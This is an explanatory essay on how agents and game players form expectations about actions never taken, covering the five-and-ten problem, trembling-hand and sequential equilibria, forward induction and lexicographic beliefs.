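# Forced randomness and the actions an agent never takes: trembles, exploration and the chicken rule

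## Why can an agent lack a usable answer about actions it never takes?

Forced randomness addresses a gap in theories of choice. Most of these theories have an agent work out what it expects from each available action and then take the action with the best expectation. The agent therefore needs an expectation for every action, including those it will turn down, but its policy (its rule for choosing) may never lead it to try those actions. An agent's expectation of what would happen if it took an action that its policy does not take is an off-policy counterfactual. Such expectations have caused problems in game theory, in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, and in the theory of embedded agents, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about. Researchers in each field have responded with a device that gives every action some chance, or at least some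 logical possibility, of happening.

### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is very small. An agent may take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents inside their environments, use this choice to show how self-knowledge can get in the way of deciding. Suppose the agent has studied its own program and is certain that it will take the 10. To justify that choice it still needs to know what the 5 would have brought. The usual tool is the conditional expectation, the expected outcome given that an action occurs, which rests on the textbook ratio for conditional probability:

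P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Let A be "the agent takes the 5" and B be "the agent ends up with 5 dollars". The agent is certain that A is false, so P(A) = 0. "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, so its probability is also zero, and P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A) becomes 0/0. Replacing B with "the agent ends up with a million dollars" also gives 0/0, so the agent's beliefs give it no reason to prefer the sensible answer to the silly one.

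Even an ordinary agent can reach this point. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one action, so a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives every other action probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that standard Bayesian theory makes the problem worse because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. An agent that knows its own source code then knows its decision before it deliberates. Real agents don't know every logical truth, but they may still work out their own behaviour in a problem this simple.

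One response is to deny that an agent must assign probability zero to an act it never takes. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, cites several philosophers who hold that a person deliberating about an act need not, or even cannot, assign a probability to doing it. They find it absurd that I should have to estimate how likely I am to do something before judging its consequences. This is plausible for people, but it helps less with a program that can read its own code. Such a program already knows enough to infer the probability of each act, and something would have to keep that inference out of its deliberation.

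Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by the ratio, so the expectation can exist even when P(A) = 0. But the ordinary rule that P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A) then becomes 0 = 0 for any value of P(B given A), so the agent's other probabilities don't constrain that value. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* considers an idealised device for answering questions about probabilities. A similar problem would arise if one stipulated that the device returns arbitrary results when the condition has probability zero, because the agent would have no reason to trust the answer it got.

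### Undefined, untested and self-fulfilling expectations

An agent can have no answer about an action it never takes, a bad answer that has no effect, or a bad answer that does damage. Discussions of the five-and-ten problem often fail to distinguish these faults. In each case below, the agent chooses between the same two bills, a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

Undefined expectation: The agent is certain that it takes the 10. What it expects given that it takes the 5 comes out as 0/0.

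The agent always takes the 10 and falsely believes that taking the 5 would bring it only 2 dollars. It never tests this belief, so nothing it sees will ever correct it.

An agent's expectation can be self-fulfilling. If it believes that taking the 10 would bring it nothing, it takes the 5 and never finds out whether it was right about the 10.

An untested expectation may be harmless. The agent in the example still takes the right bill, and Demski and Garrabrant note that people can hold absurd views about what would have to be true for them to take the 5 ("I'd have to be blind!") and still choose well. An error causes trouble when it makes the better action look worse than the alternative. If an agent that learns from experience wrongly thinks the 5 would bring 20 dollars, it takes the 5, receives 5 dollars and revises its estimate. But if it wrongly thinks the 10 would bring nothing, it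 avoids the 10 and so doesn't discover the error. Demski and Garrabrant call a false expectation that survives only because the agent avoids the action a spurious counterfactual.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives a precise construction of the self-fulfilling case. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements through a market of simple traders, none of whom can make unlimited profit at bounded risk. The agent checks the market's prices for "money, given that I take the 5" and "money, given that I take the 10", and takes the bill with the higher price. Suppose one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that become void if their condition is false. The trader prices the 5 correctly and the 10 far too low, so the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate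 and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. No other trader has enough money to shift the prices much, so the agent keeps taking the 5 even though the market still satisfies the definition of a logical inductor.

Agents that decide by searching for proofs can do even worse. They can prove that the 10 is worthless and then take the 5. This follows from Löb's theorem, which concerns what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

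In the discussion under the post, a reader suggested a simple remedy: subsidise traders who bet on every action, so that the market always gives each one at least a small probability. Another replied that this would not affect the wealthy trader, whose contracts on the 10 lose money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. Giving that action a positive probability does not settle any bets. I find this reply decisive, and it matters well beyond markets. Believing that every action is possible avoids the division by zero but provides no evidence about what the actions do.

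### "Given that I do it" and "if I were to do it"

Even a well-defined conditional expectation may not show what an action would change. Suppose it rains on one day in five, and a commuter carries an umbrella on nine rainy days out of ten and on one dry day out of ten. Given that she carries it today, the chance of rain is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. If she carried it today because a friend had asked to borrow it, the chance of rain would still be 20 per cent. The conditional probability is higher than this counterfactual one because her carrying the umbrella is normally evidence of rain but does not cause it.

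English grammar marks the same difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a well-known pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows.

Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should rank actions. Evidential decision theory ranks them by conditional expectation, while causal decision theory ranks them by what they would bring about. In David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, the agent considers hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend on its acts. It scores an action A by summing, over every K, P(K) times the utility of K and A together. The sum doesn't divide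 by P(A), so an action of probability zero still gets a score.

That is an advantage, but Soares and Fallenstein object that the causal method needs a model in which the agent's action is a single item that can be set by hand. They add that nobody has said how to draw such a model when the action arises from a mass of transistors inside the world being modelled. A hypothesis about what an untried action would cause can also be as untested as a conditional expectation.

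The two theories disagree most famously about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent may take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, conditional expectation gives 990,000 dollars for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. But the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, and taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more whatever it holds, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. A problem is called Newcomblike if its outcome depends on a prediction or copy of the agent as well as on the agent's act.

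### Mixing in a little of everything

The common repair for the missing expectation is to replace the agent's intended policy π with a mixture. Let q be a policy that gives every action positive probability, and let ε (epsilon) be a small positive number. The mixed policy takes action a with probability

(1 − ε) π(a) + ε q(a)

Suppose the agent intends to take the 10, q is a fair coin and ε is 0.02. The agent then takes the 5 with probability 0.01. The probability that it takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars is also 0.01, so the ratio is 1, which is the correct value. If ε is 0.0002, both probabilities are a hundred times smaller and the ratio is still 1. Because ε cancels, the ratio stays at 1 as ε approaches zero, even though the formula gives 0/0 when ε is exactly zero.

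*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for agents that predict their own actions. These agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes the agent. The agent's model must have a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that it gives positive probability to every history and every next action. Including a uniformly random universe among the hypotheses is enough to ensure this at the start. But an agent with a deterministic policy gradually learns what that policy is, and in the limit the probability of every other action falls to zero. For that case, Meulemans and colleagues mix the true distribution with a second one, q, that covers every possibility, and let the weight ε on q go to zero. In the limit, the probabilities conditional on an action come from the true distribution if it gives that action positive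 probability, and entirely from q otherwise.

So the answer depends on q, however small the probability of deviating, ε, becomes. Consider a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, where mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose both agents cooperate, and one considers defecting. If the agents deviate together under q, then given that this agent defects, its twin does too, and the payoff is 1. Cooperating is therefore better, which is how Meulemans and colleagues make cooperation an equilibrium. If the agents instead deviate independently, the twin almost certainly still cooperates, so defecting gives 3 and is the better choice.

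Instead of choosing q, one might rely on the uncertainty that any physical agent has about itself. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) takes roughly this approach. It considers only reasoners with "imperfect knowledge", who give every possible decision a positive probability. Its justification is that a decision-maker may change slightly between inspection and action.

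Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. If it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best action looks bad. The expected value is well defined, but it reflects damage that the action indicates and does not cause, as with the commuter's umbrella. An agent that relies on this value keeps to the poor action.

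### Assumed, carried out or threatened

Trembles, exploration and the chicken rule all keep open the possibility of actions an agent would otherwise never take, but they differ in whether the agent ever takes them. A tremble is a small probability, assumed in the analysis of a game, that a player makes a move other than the one intended. The idea goes back to Selten's *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975). Weibull's *Lecture 4* (2015) describes players who know that they sometimes, perhaps very rarely, make mistakes, and treats full rationality as the limit when the mistakes disappear. The theorist lets the probability of a mistake, ε, go to zero and studies the equilibria that remain. Since the mistakes are only assumed, no player has to make one or learns anything from one.

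Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it judges best. An agent that thinks the 10 is worthless will eventually take it, receive 10 dollars and have a reason to change its mind. Such evidence would also correct the wealthy trader's false prices. But the agent has to take some bad actions to get this evidence, and random actions may have different results from deliberate ones. For example, a guard's unpredictable theft reveals little about how employers treat a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

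Whether exploration is justified or a hack depends partly on how often the agent will choose. In the comments on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one reader called exploration a hack and said that good decisions should not need a trembling hand. Another asked why, then, nearly all algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payoffs, rely on it. The reply was that a bandit player explores early in order to choose better later. In a one-shot problem the agent has no later choices to improve, so exploration serves only to make the expectation well-defined.

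The chicken rule, which involves no ε, requires an agent to take an action at once if it ever proves that it will not take that action. Suppose the agent's reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If it proved "I will not take the 5", the rule would make it take the 5, and the statement would be false. A sound agent therefore never finds such a proof, and the rule never forces it to act. It can take the 10 every time without ever being able to prove beforehand that it will not take the 5.

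## How do trembling hands settle beliefs about moves that no player makes?

Game theorists ran into the missing expectation in games where players take turns. A player's best move often depends on how someone else would answer a different move that nobody ends up making. The game below shows most of the difficulties with only two decision points.

Player 1 can stay out of a market, which gives her 2 and ends the game, or enter in one of two ways, L or R. If she enters, player 2 learns that she has entered but not how, and he picks l or r. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second. Player 2's payoff from Out doesn't affect what follows.

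| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **L** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

### A threat that costs nothing

A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing hers while the others keep theirs. A strategy here is a complete plan, including choices for situations that the plan itself prevents. In his survey *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), Van Damme interprets such a list as a norm of behaviour. If everyone knows the norm and expects the others to follow it, nobody has a reason to depart from it.

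In one Nash equilibrium of the entry game, player 1 plays L and player 2 plays l. Player 1 gets 3, her highest payoff, and player 2 would lose 1 by switching to r. In another, player 1 stays out and player 2 plans to play r. Player 1 would get 0 from L and 1 from R, so she prefers the 2 from staying out. Player 2 cannot gain by changing his plan, because he never gets to move. He could also plan to randomise. If he picks l with probability q, L gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3q, and Out remains a best choice as long as q is at most 2/3.

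The Nash condition judges player 2's plan by its expected payoff at the start of the game, which weights each situation by its probability. His decision point is off-path, meaning that play reaches it with probability zero when both players follow the equilibrium. All his plans therefore tie. Yet player 1 stays out only because of what he would do there. (Nash equilibrium at least requires her to predict his plan correctly, while self-confirming equilibrium, a notion from the theory of learning, drops even that.)

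Whether r is a sensible answer depends on how player 2 thinks she came in. Let μ be the probability he gives to L once he sees that she has entered. Then l brings him μ and r brings him 1 − μ, so he should pick l if μ is above one half and r if it is below. The ratio formula gives

μ = P(L) / (P(L) + P(R)),

and when player 1 is certain to stay out this is 0/0. It is the five-and-ten problem again, except that the agent who lacks the expectation is now someone else, and the first player's choice depends on how he fills the gap.

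Selten had proposed a first repair in 1965, which he later called subgame perfection. It requires the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that is a complete game in itself. If R did not exist, this would be enough. Player 2 would know that entry meant L, and he would not carry out a threat to answer r, because he would give up 1 for nothing. But with both L and R available, player 2 cannot tell his two possible positions apart, so they form what game theorists call an information set. No subgame starts there, because a complete game cannot begin with a player who does not know where he is. Subgame perfection therefore allows Out with r. Selten conceded in 1975 that his earlier definition had not removed all the difficulties with unreached parts of a game, and that calling it "perfect" had been premature.

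### The perturbed game

Selten's new definition assumes that players occasionally make mistakes, or trembles. At each information set, a player follows her intended strategy with probability 1 − ε. With a small probability ε, some unspecified psychological mechanism determines her choice instead, and it gives every available choice a positive probability. Her actual behaviour is therefore the mixture from the previous section. The perturbed game is the original game with these mistakes built in and known to everyone. Play now reaches every information set with positive probability, so the ratio formula is always defined and a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game must prescribe a best reply at every information set.

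The theorist then lets the mistake probabilities shrink to zero. A list of strategies is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game if, for at least one sequence of vanishing mistakes, it is the limit of equilibria of the perturbed games. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what she once knew or did, has at least one perfect equilibrium. For games in which each player makes only one choice, he also gave a test that is easier to apply by hand. A proposed equilibrium passes if some sequence of strategy lists gives every choice positive probability and converges to the equilibrium, and if each player's proposed strategy is a best reply to every list in the sequence.

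Suppose, then, that player 1 intends Out but slips to L with probability a and to R with probability b. Player 2's belief after entry is μ = a/(a + b). The overall chance of a slip cancels and only the ratio of the two trembles is left. Let R be the commoner mistake, with b = ε and a = ε². Then

μ = ε² / (ε² + ε) = ε / (1 + ε).

At ε = 0.01 this is about 0.01, and it goes to zero with ε. Player 2 is nearly sure of R and answers r. If instead a = ε and b = ε², then μ = 1/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 at ε = 0.01 and goes to one as ε goes to zero. Player 2 is then nearly sure of L and answers l. Both versions of player 1 almost never slip, and an observer might not be able to tell them apart after watching a thousand rounds.

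The first pair of rates shows that Out with r is trembling-hand perfect. If player 2 intends r but slips to l with probability ε, player 1 expects 3ε from L, 1 − ε from R and 2 from Out, so Out is her best reply, and r is his. The second pair of rates would not support Out, because player 2 would answer l and player 1 would then choose L, expecting nearly 3. But the definition requires only one supporting sequence. L with l is also trembling-hand perfect, and all small trembles support it because both players strictly prefer their choices.

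So Selten's definition makes player 2's belief well-defined but doesn't exclude any outcome of this game. Out survives because player 2 can believe that player 1 played R, even though Out strictly dominates R, meaning that it gives player 1 a higher payoff whatever player 2 does.

The definition rules out equilibria in which a strategy is good only if nobody ever slips. Suppose two partners each choose a or b, and each receives 1 if both choose a and nothing otherwise. Both choosing b is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can change the result alone. It is not perfect, because any chance that the other partner picks a makes a the better choice.

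### Why each decision point trembles on its own

When a player moves more than once, the theorist also has to decide whether one slip makes another more likely. In a second game, adapted from van Damme's examples, player 1 can stop at once, which gives each player x. If she goes on, player 2 can either stop, which gives each player 1, or trust her. If he trusts her, she moves again and picks either a, which gives each player 3, or d, which gives each 0.

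When x is 2, player 1 prefers a at her last move, so player 2 should trust her and she should go on. Solving a game from the end like this is called backward induction, and here it gives both players 3.

Suppose, however, that trembles affect whole plans. Player 1 intends to stop, but with probability ε she carries out the plan "go on, then d" and with probability ε² the plan "go on, then a". If player 2 sees her go on, he concludes that she will almost certainly choose d. Trusting her is then worth about 3ε to him, so he stops. Player 1 would get only about 1 by going on, so she stops and takes 2. The poor outcome survives because player 2 believes that a player who slips once will then do something foolish.

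Selten excluded such beliefs by making mistakes at different information sets independent. Van Damme describes these mistakes as "momentary insanity". In Selten's agent normal form, a separate agent acts for the player at each of her information sets. All her agents have the same payoffs, but none controls what another does. If the first agent continues by mistake, the second still intends a and picks it with probability close to 1. Player 2 therefore expects a payoff of nearly 3 from trusting her, so he does, and the only perfect equilibrium is the one that backward induction gives.

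Independence also means that a player must treat her own later moves like those of a stranger. Van Damme gives a case in which player 1 can secure a good result by making an easy choice herself later or by leaving an equally easy choice to player 2. If she thinks she is more likely to make a mistake than player 2, she leaves the choice to player 2. This is a perfect equilibrium, but her strategy is weakly dominated because planning to make the choice herself is never worse and sometimes better. In a related notion, quasi-perfect equilibrium, a player allows for the mistakes of others but not for her own future ones. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, point out that this notion can select strategies that are weakly dominated if we treat each of a player's decisions as made by a separate player. Their combination of the two notions avoids both kinds of dominated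 strategy.

### Making the belief part of the equilibrium

In Selten's definition, player 2's belief is a by-product of the trembles. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) makes beliefs part of the solution. A solution has two parts, which Bonanno together calls an assessment. The first part gives each player's probabilities over choices at every information set. The second gives probabilities over the positions that the player cannot tell apart at each information set. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions.

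The first is sequential rationality. At every information set, including those off the path, the player's strategy must be the best one for the rest of the game, given her beliefs there and the strategies of the others. The second is consistency, which ties the beliefs to the strategies. There must be a sequence of strategies s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on that give every choice positive probability and converge to the equilibrium strategies, such that for each position y in an information set h

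belief in y = limit of P(y) / P(h),

where the probabilities on the right come from the strategies in the sequence. On the path this is just Bayes' rule. Off the path it is a ratio of trembles.

In the entry game, consistency allows player 2 to hold any belief about whether player 1 chose L or R. If player 1 slips to L with probability mε and to R with probability (1 − m)ε, the probability of L given a slip is m for every ε, and therefore also in the limit as ε goes to zero. Out and r form a sequential equilibrium with any belief m up to one half.

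Consistency begins to constrain beliefs when more than one belief depends on the same slip. If a third player also saw only that player 1 had entered, he and player 2 would need the same μ, because a single sequence of trembles has to produce both beliefs. As van Damme puts it, the players must share a common theory of deviations. Weaker notions, usually called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, can allow two players with the same information to explain an unexpected move differently.

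Kreps and Wilson give an informal account of where the beliefs come from that does not involve trembles. They suggest that a player who sees something the equilibrium rules out forms a new hypothesis about how the others have been playing, one that makes the observation possible, and applies Bayes' rule to that. In the entry game, the new hypothesis might be that player 1 planned R from the start. Beliefs that can be formed this way are called structurally consistent, and Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are of this kind. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) shows that the claim is false and describes a game in which no sequential equilibrium has structurally consistent beliefs. Van Damme is not troubled by this, because he thinks the informal account was flawed from the start. It has a player believe that the others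 have departed from the equilibrium so far but will follow it from now on, and in some games a past departure implies a future one. His objection is a good one, but it leaves consistency without its intended intuitive motivation, and Kreps and Wilson themselves had doubts about whether a limit of trembles was the right definition.

A perfect equilibrium requires best replies to opponents who occasionally slip, while a sequential equilibrium requires them only in the limit, as the chance of a slip goes to zero. The two partners who both choose b are therefore in a sequential equilibrium but not a perfect one. Every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and the reverse fails only when payoffs tie in special ways. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, complete a line of results showing that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium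 coincide in generic games, that is, for all payoffs except such ties. The choice among these three definitions therefore matters much less than the choice of trembles.

### Costly mistakes and deliberate ones

Roger Myerson proposed in 1978 that players try harder to avoid mistakes that hurt their payoffs more. In what he called an ε-proper strategy profile, each player uses every one of her strategies with positive probability. If one strategy does worse than another against what the others do, she uses it at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero.

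In the second game, properness removes the poor outcome even when trembles apply to whole plans. Player 2 intends to stop but sometimes trusts by mistake, so "go on, then a" is slightly better for player 1 than "go on, then d". Properness therefore requires that player 1 choose the second plan by mistake much less often than the first. Player 2 should then expect a and trust her. Van Damme reports more generally that a proper equilibrium of the table of strategies and payoffs yields a sequential equilibrium outcome in every game tree with that table.

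In the entry game, however, Myerson's condition supports the belief that looked unreasonable. If player 2 answers r, player 1 gets almost nothing from L and almost 1 from R. L is then the worse mistake and must be much rarer than R, so player 2 should infer R and answer r. Out with r is therefore a proper equilibrium. The reasoning is circular, because L is the worse mistake only if player 2 would take it for R, and he takes it for R because worse mistakes are rarer. If he answered l instead, L would be player 1's best move.

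Forward induction starts from what player 1 could have been trying to achieve. She could have had 2 by staying out. Entering by R gives her at most 1, but entering by L gives her 3 if player 2 answers l. If she entered deliberately and is rational, she chose L. Player 2 should therefore set μ at 1 and answer l, and player 1, who can foresee this, should enter. This argument, which Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens developed in 1986, selects L with l. Van Damme discusses a game with the same structure and finds deliberate entry a much more convincing explanation than an unintended slip.

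Govindan and Wilson (2009), in *On Forward Induction*, define the idea formally. They call a strategy relevant for an outcome if it is a best reply in at least one weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome. In a weakly sequential equilibrium, a player's strategy needs to be optimal only at the information sets that the strategy itself does not exclude. An outcome satisfies forward induction if it comes from such an equilibrium in which players who see a move consistent with some relevant strategy give positive probability only to relevant strategies. In one equilibrium with the outcome Out, player 2 believes L and R are equally likely and picks l with probability 2/3. L is then worth 2 to player 1, the same as Out, so L is relevant. R is not relevant, so after entry player 2 must believe that player 1 chose L. He answers l, which makes player 1 prefer to enter, so Out does not satisfy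 forward induction.

Kohlberg and Mertens had a further argument, which does not rely on reading anyone's intentions. Players can always randomise, so listing a particular random mixture as an extra option should not change the solution of a game. Add to the entry game an option X, which means "stay out with probability 3/4, enter by L with probability 1/4". X gives player 1 an expected 1.5 against r and 2.25 against l, so it is better than R in both cases. Now apply Myerson's condition to Out with r. The mistake that loses player 1 the least is X, followed by R and then L. R can occur at most ε times as often as X, and whenever X leads to entry, it does so by L. The odds of L against R are therefore at least 1/(4ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Player 2 must then answer l, so Out with r is no longer proper. It satisfies Myerson's condition in one description of the game and fails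 it in another, although player 1 can do the same things in both.

Govindan and Wilson prove that, in two-player games with generic payoffs, an outcome satisfies forward induction if every game that differs only by such redundant options has a sequential equilibrium with that outcome. In these games, forward induction therefore follows from sequential rationality and the principle that redundant options should make no difference.

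One could also require an equilibrium to survive all small trembles, not just one convenient sequence. Kohlberg and Mertens's original definition of stability does this for sets of equilibria. Suppose slips in the entry game lead to L ten times as often as to R. Player 1 never chooses R on purpose, so player 2 assigns L a probability of at least 10/11. He answers l, she enters, and no equilibrium of the perturbed game lies near Out. The equilibrium with L and l survives every small tremble. In many games no single equilibrium meets this stricter requirement, so Kohlberg and Mertens worked with sets. *Sequentially Stable Outcomes* (Dilmé, 2023) requires only that, for every small enough tremble, there is an approximate equilibrium near the given outcome. Every finite game has such an outcome, and these outcomes satisfy versions of forward induction.

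Forward induction can also undermine itself. Van Damme considers two players choosing between two meeting places. If both go to player 1's favourite, she gets 3 and player 2 gets 1. If both go to his favourite, the payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get nothing. Before they choose, player 1 may publicly burn one unit of her payoff. Burning it and then going to his favourite would give her at most zero, while she can guarantee herself 3/4 by randomising without burning the unit. So if she burns it, player 2 should infer that she will go to her favourite and go there too, which leaves her with 2. But if she does not burn it, she must be hoping for more than 2, so he should again infer that she will go to her favourite, and she gets 3 without burning the unit.

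By this argument, a rational player 1 never burns the unit. If player 2 sees her burn it, she has evidently not followed the argument, and he has no clear reason to adopt the interpretation of burning from which the argument starts. The entry game doesn't have this problem, because a player 1 who follows the argument there does enter by L.

### When a deviation is evidence about the player

If trembles are independent, a player treats a deviation he has just seen as an accident that reveals nothing about future play. This is hardest to accept when the deviation is plainly foolish. Suppose x is 4 in the second game. Player 1 gets 4 by stopping and at most 3 by going on, so if player 2 gets to move, he has just seen her give up at least 1. On Selten's account, he should still be almost certain that she will choose sensibly next time, and he should trust her.

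Binmore rejects this in *Rationality and Backward Induction*. He argues that a player who deviates from rational play is behaving irrationally, and that the others would be foolish to ignore that evidence when they plan their replies. He thinks any adequate model of a player must cover irrational as well as rational behaviour. His main example is Rosenthal's Centipede, a game in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. Under backward induction, each player should end it at the first opportunity.

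The objection grows stronger with every deviation. Suppose a player slips independently with probability one in a thousand at each move, and her opponent has seen her pass ten times when she should have ended the game. The probability of ten such slips is 10⁻³⁰. If the opponent initially gave a one-in-a-million chance that she always passes, that explanation is now 10²⁴ times as probable as ten slips, because it made the ten passes certain, and he should expect an eleventh.

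A defender of independent trembles can reply that the probability of such a person also goes to zero in the limit. But then the answer depends on whether that probability goes to zero faster than the tenth power of the slip rate, so the theorist is again choosing the ratio of two vanishing quantities.

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, also doubts that one can justify sequential rationality in parts of a game that players reach only by violating it. He therefore weakens the requirement and introduces weakly sequential equilibrium. In the second game with x = 2, player 1's plan to stop first rules out reaching her later move. Reny's condition does not restrict that move, so her plan may include d. Player 2 is then right to stop if player 1 goes on, and player 1 is right to stop first. The poor outcome, which independent trembles had removed,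 is acceptable again. *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* (Reny, 1995) goes further and shows that the players' rationality cannot be common belief throughout every possible play of a game. When x is 4, for example, player 2 cannot still believe that player 1 is rational after player 1 goes on.

Robert Aumann defended backward induction by proving that play follows the backward-induction path if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on). He insisted that the theorem doesn't cover what would happen off that path. Binmore answers that the theorem then can't show that staying on the path is rational, because whether a choice is rational depends on what the alternatives would have brought. This is a fair objection to any account of choice that leaves out what would follow from actions the agent never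 takes.

Small doubts about payoffs can do the same damage as doubts about rationality. The second game with x = 2 shows this if player 1 has a tiny chance of being an unusual type who gets 4 if player 2 stops or if she herself plays d. Only she knows her type. The unusual player 1 goes on and would play d if player 2 trusted her. Player 2 sees her go on, infers that she is the unusual type, and stops. The ordinary player 1 would get only 1 by going on, so she stops for 2. This is an equilibrium however small the chance is, and everyone in it has good reasons for their actions. Player 1's deviation at her first move and her choice of d at her second are correlated because both come from the same hidden payoffs.

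Van Damme reports stronger results by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine. If some players might know more about another player's payoffs than that player does, vanishingly small doubts about payoffs can justify every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, including those that subgame perfection excludes. Van Damme concludes that equilibrium refinements may be the wrong tool when the model of the game is incomplete. *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) connects these approaches by studying equilibria that can be approximated by equilibria of nearby games. The nearby games have slightly altered payoffs and small probabilities of "behavioural types", players who simply act in a fixed way. The equilibria that can be approximated this way are Reny's weakly sequential equilibria. For generic payoffs, they are also the equilibria that Selten's trembles allow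 when the trembles apply to whole plans.

In a passage that van Damme quotes, Selten concedes to critics of the tremble that absolutely rational players make no mistakes. But he thinks one must not exclude mistakes completely when interpreting equilibrium in games with several moves, and he proposes to treat complete rationality "as a limiting case of incomplete rationality". He and Ulrike Leopold explained why in 1982. To check that a choice is optimal, one must consider what would have happened if the player had made a choice that a rational player rejects. Philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker evaluate such a counterfactual by looking at the most similar world in which its condition holds. A perturbed game describes such a world, in which the players are the same except that a hand slipped. Richard Jeffrey's test of whether a decision is ratifiable also relies on the possibility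 that an agent decides on one act and performs another.

On this reading, the rationale for treating trembles as independent is that a world with one isolated slip is closer to the original than a world in which the player has different aims or cannot reason. This is plausible for a single deviation, provided that the game already includes every real doubt about the players. It is much less plausible after ten deviations, because a world with ten unrelated accidents hardly seems closer than a world with one unusual player.

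### Beliefs after impossible events, without any trembles

Trembles are not the only way to get a well-defined belief after an event of probability zero. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each built theories in which conditional probability comes first, as Hájek also recommends, and Myerson brought the idea into game theory. A conditional probability system gives a value P(B given A) for every possible event A, including events that have probability zero at the start. The values given any one event behave like ordinary probabilities, with P(A given A) = 1, and a chain rule connects the different conditions. If A is part of B and B is part of C, then

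P(A given C) = P(A given B) × P(B given C).

In the entry game, let C be everything that might happen, B be entry, and A be entry by L. If player 1 is certain to stay out, player 2 still has a belief μ without any ε, but the rule leaves its value open, as Hájek's approach did. The axioms do keep player 2's beliefs coherent with one another. Suppose there were a third way of entering, and after entry he gave L probability 0.2 and R probability 0.3. If he then learned that player 1 had entered by either L or R, he would have to give L probability 0.4.

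Myerson proved in 1986 that, with finitely many possibilities, these systems are exactly the limits of ordinary conditional probabilities from distributions that give every possibility positive probability. So a theorist can replace a sequence of trembles with such a system, and vice versa. Different players' slips need not be independent in these systems, so a theorist who wants independence must add it as a condition.

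Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel took a related approach in 1991. In their theory a player's belief is an ordered list of probability distributions. She compares two actions by their expected payoffs under the first distribution. Only if they tie does she look at the second, and only if they tie again does she look at the third, in the way that a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. These are lexicographic probabilities. Player 2 might have this list in the entry game:

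1. Player 1 stays out.
2. Player 1 enters by R.
3. Player 1 enters by L.

Under the first distribution, player 2 never moves, so l and r tie. Under the second, r gives him 1 and l gives him 0, so he plans r. If entry by L comes second and entry by R third instead, he plans l. The original order corresponds to trembles of ε for R and ε² for L, and swapping the last two distributions corresponds to swapping those rates. In both cases he is as certain as he can be that player 1 stays out, and no player actually trembles.

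The ordered list also explains the difference between perfect and sequential equilibrium in the example of the two partners. A partner who is certain that the other will choose b is indifferent between a and b. A conditional probability system does not break this tie, but with lexicographic probabilities she turns to the next distribution in the list, in which the other partner chooses a, and so she prefers a.

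Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel used such lists to restate the refinements of Nash equilibrium. Out with r is perfect if some list that includes all of player 1's strategies makes r player 2's best plan. Myerson's condition requires costlier mistakes to come later in the list, so R comes before L in the entry game. Forward induction puts L before R, because only L could have been worth choosing. The axioms don't favour either order, and player 2 never sees anyone enter, so he has no experience to help him choose between them.

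## What does random exploration teach a reinforcement learner, and what does it miss?

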